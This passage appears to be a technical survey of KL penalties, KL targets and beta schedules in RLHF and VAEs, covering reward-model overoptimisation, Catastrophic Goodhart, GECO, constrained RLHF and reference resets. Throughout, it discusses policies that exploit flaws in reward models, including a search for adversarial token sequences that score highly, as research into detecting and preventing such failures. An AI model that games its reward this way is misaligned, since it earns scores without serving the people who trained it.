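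Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters performed best at almost the same KL, so a KL target may carry over between policy sizes, although two sizes are not much evidence. It does not carry over between optimisers, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimise.

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to estimate the value of retraining the reward model during RL. Splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add B·d·log k to the gold reward. At the KL where the gold reward peaks for a single round, using two rounds would increase the gain by 69%. This assumes that A and B stay the same and that d adds up across rounds, and they tested neither assumption.

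### Does a penalty do more than early stopping?

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied β and found that the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A penalised run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL as an unpenalised one but levelled off earlier, so the penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

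If this holds generally, the simplest way to use a KL target is to train without a penalty, save checkpoints and keep the one with the best gold reward. But the result comes from one set-up with mostly default PPO settings, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also could not explain why PPO's limit on each step seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. In Ackermann and colleagues' AlpacaFarm experiments, every run used early stopping, and a tuned penalty still helped. Early stopping is a good baseline, but a penalty is worth testing against it.

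The synthetic design is also limited by its gold reward model, which is an imperfect stand-in for people. The curves leave out any mismatch between that model's scores and what people want.

### Later revisions of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curve to methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure, the reinforcement learning curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The two columns of the table above are therefore better read as a range than as exact values for each method.

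Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons improved the gold reward, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has an independent Gaussian gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in gold reward is at most

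σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first limit, σ·√(2K), is the Gaussian frontier from earlier sections. The second arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so the best the policy can do is pick the best of those 2pM.

The useful KL therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data adds 0.69 nats, and multiplying it by 100 adds 4.6 nats. Since nobody knows p for a real dataset, the formula is better for adjusting a target that already works than for setting the first one. The formula also assumes that we learn nothing about a third response from comparing two others, whereas a real reward model generalises to responses it has not seen.

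Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. M itself explained only 57%. These fits are for the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. The tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference policy, with n up to 8,192 (a KL of 8 nats), instead of trained policies.

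A more basic problem is that the reward model can score one policy less accurately than another at the same KL. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the text in the reward model's training data and used it to flag tokens that were very unlikely to appear there. Across three PPO runs, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the policy's response had no flagged tokens, and on 58% to 62% when it had some.

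One method gives flagged tokens a very low value during training. It avoided overoptimisation at larger KLs than an ordinary KL penalty could. The best KL therefore depends on which changes the policy makes, and a single target is at best an average over them.

### When a small KL is no protection

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell only after the policy had moved some distance from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a proxy can also fail at a KL close to zero. They treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and ask how often the error is extremely large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0.

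If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL below that limit. This theorem requires that the reward depend only on the finished text and that each token only extend the text, both of which hold in ordinary RLHF. If true utility is light-tailed, a KL near zero keeps average utility near the reference policy's, so essentially all of the extra reward is error.

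For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy can produce such responses with probability 10/t, which contributes at least 10 to its average reward. At t = 1,000, it produces them 1% of the time, at a KL of 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it produces one in 100,000 responses, at a KL of 0.00015 nats. Nearly every response is the same as before, so a reader who samples a few hundred outputs would probably not notice the change.

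The formula for the optimal policy leads to the same conclusion. With heavy-tailed rewards, its normalising constant Z is infinite at every β, so the objective has no maximum. A KL target does not help, because the attainable reward is also unlimited at any fixed KL above zero.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β approaches zero if the reward distribution is continuous, utility has no upper limit, and utility and error are independent and both light-tailed. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

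Gao and colleagues' measurements support that doubt. The gold reward fell in their experiments, but they show that it would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly, if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. They attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, using two open reward models: a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly Gaussian, and so did Starling's on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

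Sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These two models therefore look safe from this failure. However, a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed too, and the search may have missed better exploits.

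Limiting the reward of each response removes the danger. If rewards lie within a range of width w, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to w·√(KL/2). If w is 10, the policy at 0.08 nats in the example could gain at most 2. Limiting the average reward instead does not work, because a policy can still reach the limit with a few enormous scores.

### GECO: fix the reconstruction error and minimise the KL

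Rezende and Viola (2018), in *Taming VAEs*, constrain the reconstruction error instead of the KL. Their algorithm, GECO, minimises the KL while keeping the error within a tolerance. They argue that a tolerance is easier to choose than a target KL because it is in the units of the data, and a user can look at an image and judge whether it is close enough. They also noticed that powerful VAEs can push the error far below what a viewer can see, but only with a very large KL.

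For a reconstruction g(z) and a tolerance κ, the constraint is that the average of C = ‖x − g(z)‖² − κ² must not exceed zero. A multiplier λ turns this into the loss

KL + λ·C

Training then works as follows:

1. Start with λ = 1.
2. For each batch, encode the data, sample z, reconstruct the data and compute the average C.
3. Update a moving average of C, giving the old average a weight of 0.99 and the new value 0.01.
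4. Update the encoder and decoder to reduce KL + λ·C, with gradients flowing only through the newest value of C.
5. Multiply λ by exp(ν·C), where ν is a small step size.

If the error is above the tolerance, C is positive and λ grows, which has the same effect as lowering β, since β = 1/λ. Once the error is within the tolerance, λ shrinks and training compresses the code. The update to λ has the same form as the KL controllers that multiply β, but it responds to reconstruction error instead of KL.

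Rezende and Viola first trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with the ordinary ELBO. The reconstructions looked perfect. They then set GECO's tolerance to that VAE's reconstruction error, and GECO reached it at a lower KL.

With GECO, the KL divergence between the prior and the encoder's codes pooled over the whole dataset fell from 725 to 45 nats on CIFAR-10 and from 183 to 10 nats on coloured handwritten digits. GECO also accepted a larger reconstruction error, so part of the improvement comes from the looser tolerance rather than the algorithm.

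### Holding the proxy reward where gold reward peaks

The RLHF counterpart of GECO minimises the KL while holding the proxy reward at a chosen value. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed it for rewards with several components. They used two proxy rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One was METEOR, which scores how much a reply's wording overlaps with that of a reference reply. The other checked whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. Their gold score averaged six other measures of wording and diversity.

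They first trained on each reward alone, with no KL penalty, and in both cases the gold score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the gold score peaks the proxy point. Because the two rewards affect each other, they then fitted a surface to the gold score as a function of both and took the thresholds from its highest point. These thresholds worked better than ones chosen separately for each reward.

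Their most successful method, ξ-PPO, then minimises the KL while requiring each reward to equal its threshold. With a single reward, the policy update combines two signals:

(1 − m)·(signal to lower the KL) + m·(signal to raise the reward)

The multiplier m rises when the reward is below its threshold and falls when the reward is above it. A tanh function keeps m between −1 and 1, and a negative m pushes an excessive reward back down. For positive m, the update is equivalent to using a KL penalty with coefficient β = (1 − m)/m, so m = 0.5 gives β = 1 and m = 0.98 gives β ≈ 0.02.

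Over five seeds, ξ-PPO and a variant that only required the rewards to be at or above the thresholds had the best gold scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was fair to ordinary PPO, since its fixed reward weights came from the best of 10 runs, and finding the thresholds also took 10 runs. ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO when both trained for three times as long.

Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% gave worse final results. Lower thresholds led to faster early progress but a lower plateau, while higher ones led to overoptimisation. METEOR scores do not start at zero, so 10% of the threshold can be a large part of the total gain, and this sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that a reward target is more fragile than a KL target.

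Finding the thresholds took several runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried adjusting them during a single run, using occasional gold scores and Nelder–Mead, a standard search method. This worked well and saved a lot of computation. They caution that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the search may have started close to a good pair.

The evidence is also limited because Moskovitz and colleagues chose the gold score for showing overoptimisation, not for matching human judgement. In addition, the multipliers can oscillate, because the theory guarantees only that their average over training converges. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the final policy in RLHF with minimum thresholds for some rewards.

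### A reimplementation with clipped multipliers

Dai and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter policy with one learned reward model. They ran PPO several times without a penalty and used the lowest proxy point they found. They also replaced the tanh with clipping to between −1 and 1, because their large batches left few updates and, with the tanh, the multiplier stayed high too long after the reward reached its threshold.

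The delay comes from the shape of the tanh. In the published algorithm, the speed at which m changes depends on the slope of the tanh, which is 1 at m = 0 but only about 0.17 at m = 0.91 and 0.04 at m = 0.98. Those last two values of m correspond to β = 0.1 and β = 0.02, a common range for RLHF. The multiplier therefore moves slowest where it is most likely to be needed, a slowdown that clipping removes.

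The reimplementation kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward, the measure of response quality, continued to change, probably because many different policies can earn the same average proxy reward. Training was also less stable than with the other methods, and response lengths varied unpredictably.

### Two constraints, one frontier

Setting a KL target means maximizing the proxy reward at a given KL, while setting a reward target means minimizing the KL at a given proxy reward. Both give points on the same frontier, so the ideal policy in either case is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β) for some β. For example, with Gaussian rewards and σ = 1, a KL target of 6 nats and a reward target of 3.46 lead to the same policy.

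A reward target needs resetting whenever the reward scale changes, whereas a KL target needs resetting when the reward model becomes more or less accurate. For example, if a retrained reward model doubles the spread of its scores, a KL target still holds the KL at 6 nats, but the reward doubles to 6.93. A reward target keeps the reward at 3.46, so the KL falls to 1.5 nats.

GECO's main advantage is that users can set a threshold in terms they understand, such as pixel error, and this only partly carries over to RLHF. A reward model score of 3.46 doesn't mean anything to the user, so the threshold has to come from gold measurements. With an accurate verifiable reward, the user can again set a meaningful threshold, such as 90% correct answers at the lowest possible KL.

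A reward target may be easier to transfer between optimisers than a KL target. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. Scoring best-of-n samples with a gold measure before any training might therefore help estimate, with little compute, the proxy reward at which gold reward peaks. The estimate would be rough, because reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n.

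Neither constraint protects against a flaw in the reward that the policy can exploit with little KL. With a KL target, the policy can use all the KL it is allowed on the exploit. With a reward target, minimising the KL favours the smallest change to the policy that reaches the threshold, which may be an exploit. With heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can meet any reward target at almost zero KL and be no more useful than the reference.

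### What to log

Alemi and colleagues advise reporting rate and distortion separately, because very different VAEs can have the same ELBO. Very different policies can likewise have the same reward minus penalty. At β = 0.1, a policy with a reward of 1.0 and a KL of 5 nats scores 0.5, and so does a policy with a reward of 2.0 and a KL of 15 nats, even though its KL from the reference is three times as large. An RLHF log should therefore show the proxy reward and the KL as separate curves, along with a gold or held-out reward and the response length.

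Lambert describes how an overoptimised run typically looks. The training reward keeps climbing and the run seems healthy, while evaluations on other tasks peak and then decline. Without a held-out measure, the log shows only the healthy half. The combination of curves helps to identify the cause:

| Proxy reward | Gold or held-out reward | KL | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rising | Useful progress |
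| Rising | Falling | Rising | Overoptimisation |
| Jumping | Falling | Steady | A newly found flaw in the reward model |
| Steady | Falling | Steady or rising | A shift to worse responses with the same proxy score |
| Steady | Steady | Rising | Changes that do not affect the reward |

Length matters because many reward models favour long answers. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, responses under unpenalised PPO grew almost to the maximum length, while a KL penalty kept them shorter. But controlling length is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. In the direct alignment experiments, a length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

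Length also affects the KL itself. If the policy differs from the reference by 0.02 nats per token, lengthening a response from 200 to 400 tokens raises its KL from 4 to 8 nats. A controller with a target for the whole response would then raise the penalty coefficient, so it helps to log the KL per token as well.

The held-out measure can be a larger reward model, a stronger judge or a sample of human ratings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends human judgements along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. If held-out scores are too expensive to collect often, a warning sign from the reward model itself may help. *InfoRM* (2024) trains the reward model with a bottleneck similar to a VAE's and derives an indicator of overoptimisation from its latent space.

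Detecting a small decline in held-out scores takes many samples. When Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, unpenalised PPO won 50.8% of comparisons against the initial model after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. Detecting a 4-point drop at two standard errors takes about 1,250 independent comparisons per checkpoint. Since the gold curve is fairly flat around its peak, a few well-measured checkpoints at widely spaced KLs are more useful than many noisy ones. The final model also needs to be evaluated on fresh prompts, because choosing the best of several checkpoints on one set of prompts inflates its score on that set.

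## Raising, lowering and cycling the weight during training

A schedule is a planned change in β during training. VAE researchers raise β from near zero so that the latent variable becomes useful before the full penalty applies. RLHF should need this less, because with a fixed reward and reference policy, the final β determines the optimal policy regardless of earlier values. Several language-model studies have still reported gains from raising β, lowering it or changing the reference policy, but most lacked the runs with constant β that would show whether the schedule caused the gains.

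### Warm-up in VAEs

Bowman and colleagues used warm-up in their text VAE, raising β from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve and then holding it there. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) also credits the method to Sønderby and colleagues (2016). While β is below 1, the objective is not a lower bound on log p(x). Once β reaches 1, training maximises the ordinary ELBO, so warm-up can help only by giving that final stage a better starting point.

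Fu, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cyclical Annealing Schedule* why it helps to start with the KL weight β near zero. A full-strength penalty early in training keeps the latent variable z close to noise, so the decoder learns to predict each word from the earlier ones alone. When β is near zero, the encoder can put information into z with almost no penalty. By the time the full penalty applies, the decoder already uses z, and losing that information would make reconstruction worse.

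Junxian He and colleagues found that the encoder can also cause posterior collapse. They trained a VAE with one latent dimension on artificial sequences and compared the encoder's output with the true posterior during training. The true posterior began to move away from the prior, but the encoder lagged behind and kept giving nearly the same output for every sequence. The ELBO penalises the gap between the encoder's output and the true posterior, and training closed this gap by making z useless again. Their remedy is to update the encoder many times before each decoder update, then return to ordinary training once z stops gaining information about x, usually within five epochs.

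They also tested linear warm-ups of different lengths on the Yahoo and Yelp text collections. The loss below is the estimated negative log-likelihood per document, and all values are in nats.

| Training | Yahoo KL | Yahoo loss | Yelp KL | Yelp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up over 30,000 steps | 0.0 | 328.4 | 0.2 | 357.9 |
| Warm-up over 50,000 steps | 0.7 | 328.3 | 0.3 | 357.7 |
| Warm-up over 100,000 steps | 4.3 | 327.5 | 1.9 | 356.8 |
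| Warm-up over 120,000 steps | 7.8 | 327.5 | 2.7 | 356.9 |
| Ten-epoch warm-up with extra encoder updates | 6.7 | 326.6 | 3.7 | 355.9 |

With a ten-epoch warm-up and no extra encoder updates, the model collapsed on both datasets. The two slowest schedules kept z in use and lowered the loss by about 1 nat compared with the fastest. They also beat constant weights. He and colleagues tried four constants from 0.2 to 0.8 on Yahoo, and the best gave a loss of 328.5 with a KL of only 0.3 nats. A constant β below 1 trains the model on a different objective from the one used in the likelihood test, whereas a warm-up ends on the ordinary ELBO.

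Slow warm-up still fell about 0.9 nats short of the method with extra encoder updates, and the best warm-up length depends on the data. On Omniglot's handwritten characters, lengthening the warm-up from 30,000 to 120,000 steps raised the KL from 2.5 to 4.1 nats but slightly worsened the loss, from 89.2 to 89.3.

A high KL during warm-up doesn't prove that z is useful. The average KL is the sum of the information that z carries about x and the KL from the encoder's average output to the prior. When He et al. used the ten-epoch warm-up on Yelp, the KL rose early but the information stayed small, and z later collapsed. The encoder had moved its codes away from the prior without making the codes of different documents distinct.

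### When the effect of warm-up lasts

The benefit of warm-up can be temporary. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained image VAEs while raising β from 0 to 1 over the first 100 epochs. At epoch 80 the warm-up had reduced collapse, but by the end of training it had returned.

This happened when they fixed the decoder's noise variance σ². For a Gaussian decoder, the loss is the squared reconstruction error divided by 2σ², plus the KL, plus a term that depends only on σ². Multiplying the first two terms by 2σ² gives

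squared error + 2σ²·KL

so σ² acts as a penalty weight of its own. With σ² fixed, the penalty regains its full strength as soon as β reaches 1. When Lucas and colleagues trained σ² along with the rest of the model, it fell to a much smaller value during warm-up and less collapse remained at the end. Learning σ² without a warm-up still left many dimensions collapsed. The warm-up had a lasting effect because σ² kept the penalty weak after β had finished rising.

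In *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) analyse a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. They set the KL weight β to tanh(γt), which rises from 0 towards 1 over time t at a rate set by γ. They prove that training ends in the same steady state as with β = 1 throughout. Training reaches that state sooner than with constant β if γ is well chosen, and later if γ is very small.

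The delay arises because β can converge more slowly than the model would on its own. Late in the schedule, the gap between β and 1 shrinks like exp(−2γt). If the model would settle like exp(−kt) at a constant β of 1, any γ below k/2 slows convergence. In Ichikawa and Hukushima's example, with signal strength, noise strength and learning rate all equal to 1, k is about 0.38, so the threshold for γ is about 0.19. They also show that the model collapses however long it trains if β stays above the sum of the signal and noise strengths, so a schedule that ends above that sum fails.

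Whether a schedule changes the final model therefore depends on whether training can settle in more than one state. A text VAE can either collapse or learn to use z, and a slow warm-up makes it more likely to use z. The linear VAE reaches the same steady state with or without the warm-up.

### Cyclical annealing

Fu and colleagues repeat the warm-up several times in one run by dividing training into M cycles. In each cycle, β rises from 0 to 1 over a fraction R of the steps and then stays at 1 until the next cycle begins, when it drops back to 0. With their defaults of M = 4 and R = 0.5, each cycle in a run of 40,000 steps has 5,000 steps with β rising and 5,000 with β at 1.

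The first warm-up begins with codes from an untrained encoder, but later cycles begin with codes the encoder learned under the full penalty. While β is near zero, the decoder has another chance to learn to use them.

Fu and colleagues tested this on the Penn Treebank, with and without a learning rate that followed the same cycles:

| β | Learning rate | KL in nats | ELBO (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
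| One warm-up | Constant | 0.86 | −102.78 |
| Four cycles | Constant | 1.46 | −102.76 |
| One warm-up | Cyclical | 0.75 | −102.49 |
| Four cycles | Cyclical | 1.90 | −102.51 |

Cycling β raised the KL by a factor of 1.7 with a constant learning rate and 2.5 with a cyclical one, but changed the ELBO by only 0.02 nats. Cycling the learning rate improved the ELBO by about 0.3 nats. Models with quite different KLs had almost the same ELBO, as with Alemi and colleagues' constant weights.

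The extra KL can still be useful. In a dialogue model, cycling β instead of warming it up once raised the KL from 0.27 to 4.1 nats and reduced reconstruction perplexity from 36.2 to 29.8. In one example about choosing a college, the model trained with a single warm-up mostly repeated "i'm not sure", while the model trained with cycling gave varied replies.

Fu and colleagues did not compare the cycles with a tuned constant weight below 1, but they did cap both schedules at 0.5 to check whether a lower β could explain the result. The KL was then about 9.5 nats with either schedule, and the ELBO was much worse, at −107.0 with one warm-up and −104.7 with cycles.

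### What a schedule can change in RLHF

If the reward model and reference are fixed, a schedule that ends at β = 0.1 has the same optimal policy as a constant β of 0.1. RLHF also doesn't have the problem that warm-up solves in VAEs, because it starts with a working policy and reward model.

A schedule can still affect a run that stops early. In the small Gaussian model from the discussion of controllers, three schedules that end at β = 0.29, where the optimum is 6 nats, give the following KLs:

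| β | KL at update 300 | KL at update 600 | KL at update 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.29 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Rising from 0 to 0.29 over 600 updates | 18 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| Falling from 0.87 to 0.29 over 600 updates | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

All three runs eventually reach the same result, but at update 300 their KLs range from 1.3 to 18 nats. Someone who stopped training then would see large differences in reward and might attribute them to the schedule, even though a different constant weight could have produced the same KL.

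A short warm-up does better. If β rises to 0.29 over 200 updates, the KL is 6.1 nats at update 200, compared with 4.1 under the constant weight, and it hardly overshoots. This matches the linear VAE, where a well-chosen warm-up speeds up training but a slow one delays it. A slow warm-up is more dangerous in RLHF, though, because the policy spends hundreds of updates far from the reference with little penalty and can find flaws in the reward model. The same can happen when a controller lowers β too far at the start of a run.

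Schedules can also affect exploration. If training drives a good response's probability down to one in a million, that response will almost never appear in a batch of 1,024, so the policy cannot learn that it scores well. The optimal policy may still give the response a high probability, but training on sampled responses is unlikely to reach that policy. A stronger penalty early in training can prevent this by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, which usually spreads its probability more widely.

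A low β early in training lets the policy move quickly, while a high early β preserves variety and keeps the policy away from flaws in the reward, so the two effects favour opposite schedules.

A schedule can also apply to a KL target. Raising the controller's target from near zero, no faster than the policy can follow, keeps the early error small and prevents most of the unplanned fall in β.

### Raising the weight as the model succeeds

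Some methods tie β to the model's success instead of the number of steps. Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, argue that a model that fails most problems needs freedom to leave the reference, while one that succeeds should stay close to what already works. They train with GRPO on maths problems and set

β = 0.02·(1 + tanh(a))/2

where a is the fraction of correct answers in the current batch. β is 0.010 when every answer is wrong, 0.0146 at 50% accuracy and 0.0176 when every answer is correct. The comparison run used a constant 0.02, so the adaptive weight was always lower than its control.

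EXPO also changes which problems the model trains on, favouring those it solves about half the time. Lin and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Qwen3-8B-Base. The scores below are pass@32, the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts.

| Training | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2025 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant β, uniform sampling | 74.0 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
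| Adaptive β only | 75.2 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| New sampling only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| Both | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The adaptive weight raised the six-benchmark average by 1.1 points on its own and by 0.4 points when added to the new sampling. Both gains came entirely from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems. With the adaptive weight alone, the model solved three more of these problems, but its average on the other five benchmarks fell by 0.7 points. When the adaptive weight was added to the new sampling, the model solved one more problem and its average on the other five fell slightly.

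Lin and colleagues did not run a control with a tuned constant weight. They point out that replacing the accuracy-based factor with a constant is the same as running GRPO with a different β. A run with β at about 0.015 would have been the natural comparison. Without it, the gain could come from a lower average weight or from chance.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which also works against the intended schedule. Suppose every problem in a batch has the same success rate. If that rate rises from 50% to 95%, EXPO's β rises by 19%, but the division weakens the penalty by 56%. Together, these changes roughly halve the penalty relative to the raw reward, at the point when Lin and colleagues want it to be strongest.

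*GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) sets the KL weight using the reward of each response instead of the accuracy of the batch. Its model takes a screenshot and an instruction and outputs the coordinates of the button or other element that the instruction describes. The method multiplies β by the response's reward divided by the maximum reward of 2. A well-formatted correct answer therefore receives the full penalty, a well-formatted wrong answer receives half, and a response with no reward receives none.

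This changes the objective itself rather than only scheduling the weight, because responses to the same prompt can have different weights at the same point in training. The optimal policy may therefore differ even after training has fully converged.

Kang and colleagues reported the following accuracies on ScreenSpot, a test of this task, after 500 training steps:

| β | Scaled by reward | Accuracy |
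|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4% |
| 0 | No | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6% |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5% |

The scaled penalty beat the best of three constant weights by 1.8 points. Comparing against three constants is a better control than EXPO's, but still coarse. Scaling also lowers the average weight. If the average reward is 1.5, for example, the average weight is 0.000075, and Kang and colleagues did not test a constant near that value.

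The last row is a reason to be cautious about the 1.8 points. A weight of at most 0.000001 is almost the same as no penalty, yet that run scored 7.2 points below the one with β = 0. Variation between runs is a more likely explanation than Kang and colleagues' conclusion that β was too small, which cannot explain why a weight of zero did so much better. They report no repeated runs that would measure this variation.

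### Lowering the weight to zero

*RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) lowers β during training instead. The model answers questions about a database by writing SQL queries. It can run a draft query, look at the result and correct mistakes before answering. Most of the reward is for a final query that returns the right rows.

One schedule set the KL weight β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. On Gemma 4 E4B, the smaller of the two models tested, it raised accuracy by 2.09 points compared with keeping β at 0 throughout. With a majority vote over 16 attempts, the advantage was 1.96 points.

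Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 in the scheduled run and to 0.10 in the run without a penalty. The unpenalised run lost most of its entropy within 40 steps and its accuracy stalled, while the scheduled run kept improving past step 100. Both runs ended with β = 0, so a different final objective cannot explain the gap. The timing fits the exploration account, because the scheduled run still had a penalty during the steps when the unpenalised run was losing entropy.

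The penalty takes effect as the policy moves away from the reference, and a larger β slows that movement. After step 80, nothing pulls the policy back towards the reference, but by then it has trained on a wider range of responses.

However, the comparison shows only that an early penalty beat no penalty. Kakkar and colleagues ran no control with a constant, nonzero weight, so a fixed weight of 0.001 might have worked as well. The gain of 2.09 points, or 32 questions, is also modest for a test of 1,534 questions. If the two accuracies were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.7 points. Testing both models on the same questions should reduce that error, but the error does not include variation between training runs.

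The larger Gemma model, with 31 billion parameters, started with an entropy of only 0.17, so an early penalty had less variety to preserve. Its entropy fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 during training. Kakkar and colleagues say the schedule still gave the best progress at this size, but they give no accuracy for a run without it.

Small constant weights slowed learning in Baronio and colleagues' programming runs. Removing the penalty after the early steps might have avoided some of the slowdown, but there would then have been no penalty when the nonsense appeared.

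### Shrinking the step budget

A schedule for the KL between successive policies instead controls the size of each update. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a proposed update would change the model's next-token probabilities. If the predicted KL is q and the budget is δ, it multiplies the update by √(δ/q), up to a fixed maximum. An update with four times the allowed KL is therefore halved.

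In the main runs, the KL budget shrinks from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats per token. This reduces the largest permitted step by a factor of about 3.2, much like lowering the learning rate.

A shrinking step budget can't replace a penalty as protection against reward hacking, because small steps can still add up. In the Gaussian picture, 300 steps of 0.0002 nats each would add up to about 0.06 nats per token if their directions were unrelated, but to 18 if they all went in the same direction.

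The main comparison in *LoGRA* does not isolate the effect of the shrinking budget, because the other arm uses a different optimiser and full gradients. Zhang and colleagues also compare constant and shrinking budgets over two seeds. Two seeds are too few to detect a small difference, since the peak accuracy of their 1.5-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three seeds.

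### Resetting the reference policy

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current policy during training and leaves β unchanged. The KL to the new reference is then zero, and the policy can move away from it again.

Suppose training converges before each reset. With an original reference π₀, the first phase ends at a policy proportional to π₀·exp(r/β). That policy becomes the new reference, so the second phase multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, giving π₀·exp(2r/β). After i phases the policy is proportional to

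π₀·exp(i·r/β)

This is also the optimal policy for a KL penalty with weight β/i towards the original reference. In the ideal case, resetting the reference has the same effect as lowering the weight from β to β/2, β/3 and so on.

The three-response example from earlier shows what happens to the KL when β = 1:

| Phase | KL from the current reference | KL from the original reference | Expected reward |
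|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.21 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 2.11 | 1.96 |

The KL from the current reference shrinks while the policy moves steadily away from the original reference. Logging only the KL from the current reference would make the policy appear to be staying closer to its starting point. In the earlier version of this example, where response C exploits a flaw in the reward model, the expected gold reward falls from 0.27 after the first phase to 0.04 after the fourth. Anyone using resets should therefore keep a copy of the original reference and log the KL from it as well.

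Ackermann and colleagues compared resetting the reference with the equivalent schedule, which lowers the weight as β/i. The schedule worked better than a fixed β, but not as well as the resets. Its advantage over a fixed β may only mean that a smaller final weight was better, since the two have different optimal policies. The gap between the schedule and the resets is more informative, because they have the same optimal policy in every phase.

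Unfinished training could explain the gap. In the Gaussian model with β = 1 and four phases of 50 updates, both methods would end at a KL of 8 nats if each phase converged. After the 200 updates, the resets have reached 4.9 nats and the schedule only 3.5, while a fixed β stays at 0.5. Each reset briefly removes the penalty's gradient, so the penalty doesn't slow the first updates of each phase. Under the schedule, the penalty keeps pulling the policy towards the original reference. The three methods rank the same way by KL in this model as they did by quality in Ackermann and colleagues' comparison. Comparing them at equal KL from the original reference could rule this explanation out.

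Ackermann and colleagues offer a different explanation, that resets implicitly act as gradient regularisation. The penalty's gradient is zero just after a reset, so the policy can stay in place only if the reward's gradient is also close to zero. With the β/i schedule, the policy can settle where the reward is steep, if the penalty's gradient balances the reward's. Both explanations can be true, since resets may move the policy further and also lead it to flatter regions.

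The benefit of resets depended on the model. The win rate of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, while that of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 82.5% to 82.0%. On AlpacaFarm, where the constant weight had been tuned, resets did not consistently help. The Pythia gain is large enough to make resets worth trying, but they are not a reliable improvement on a well-chosen constant weight.

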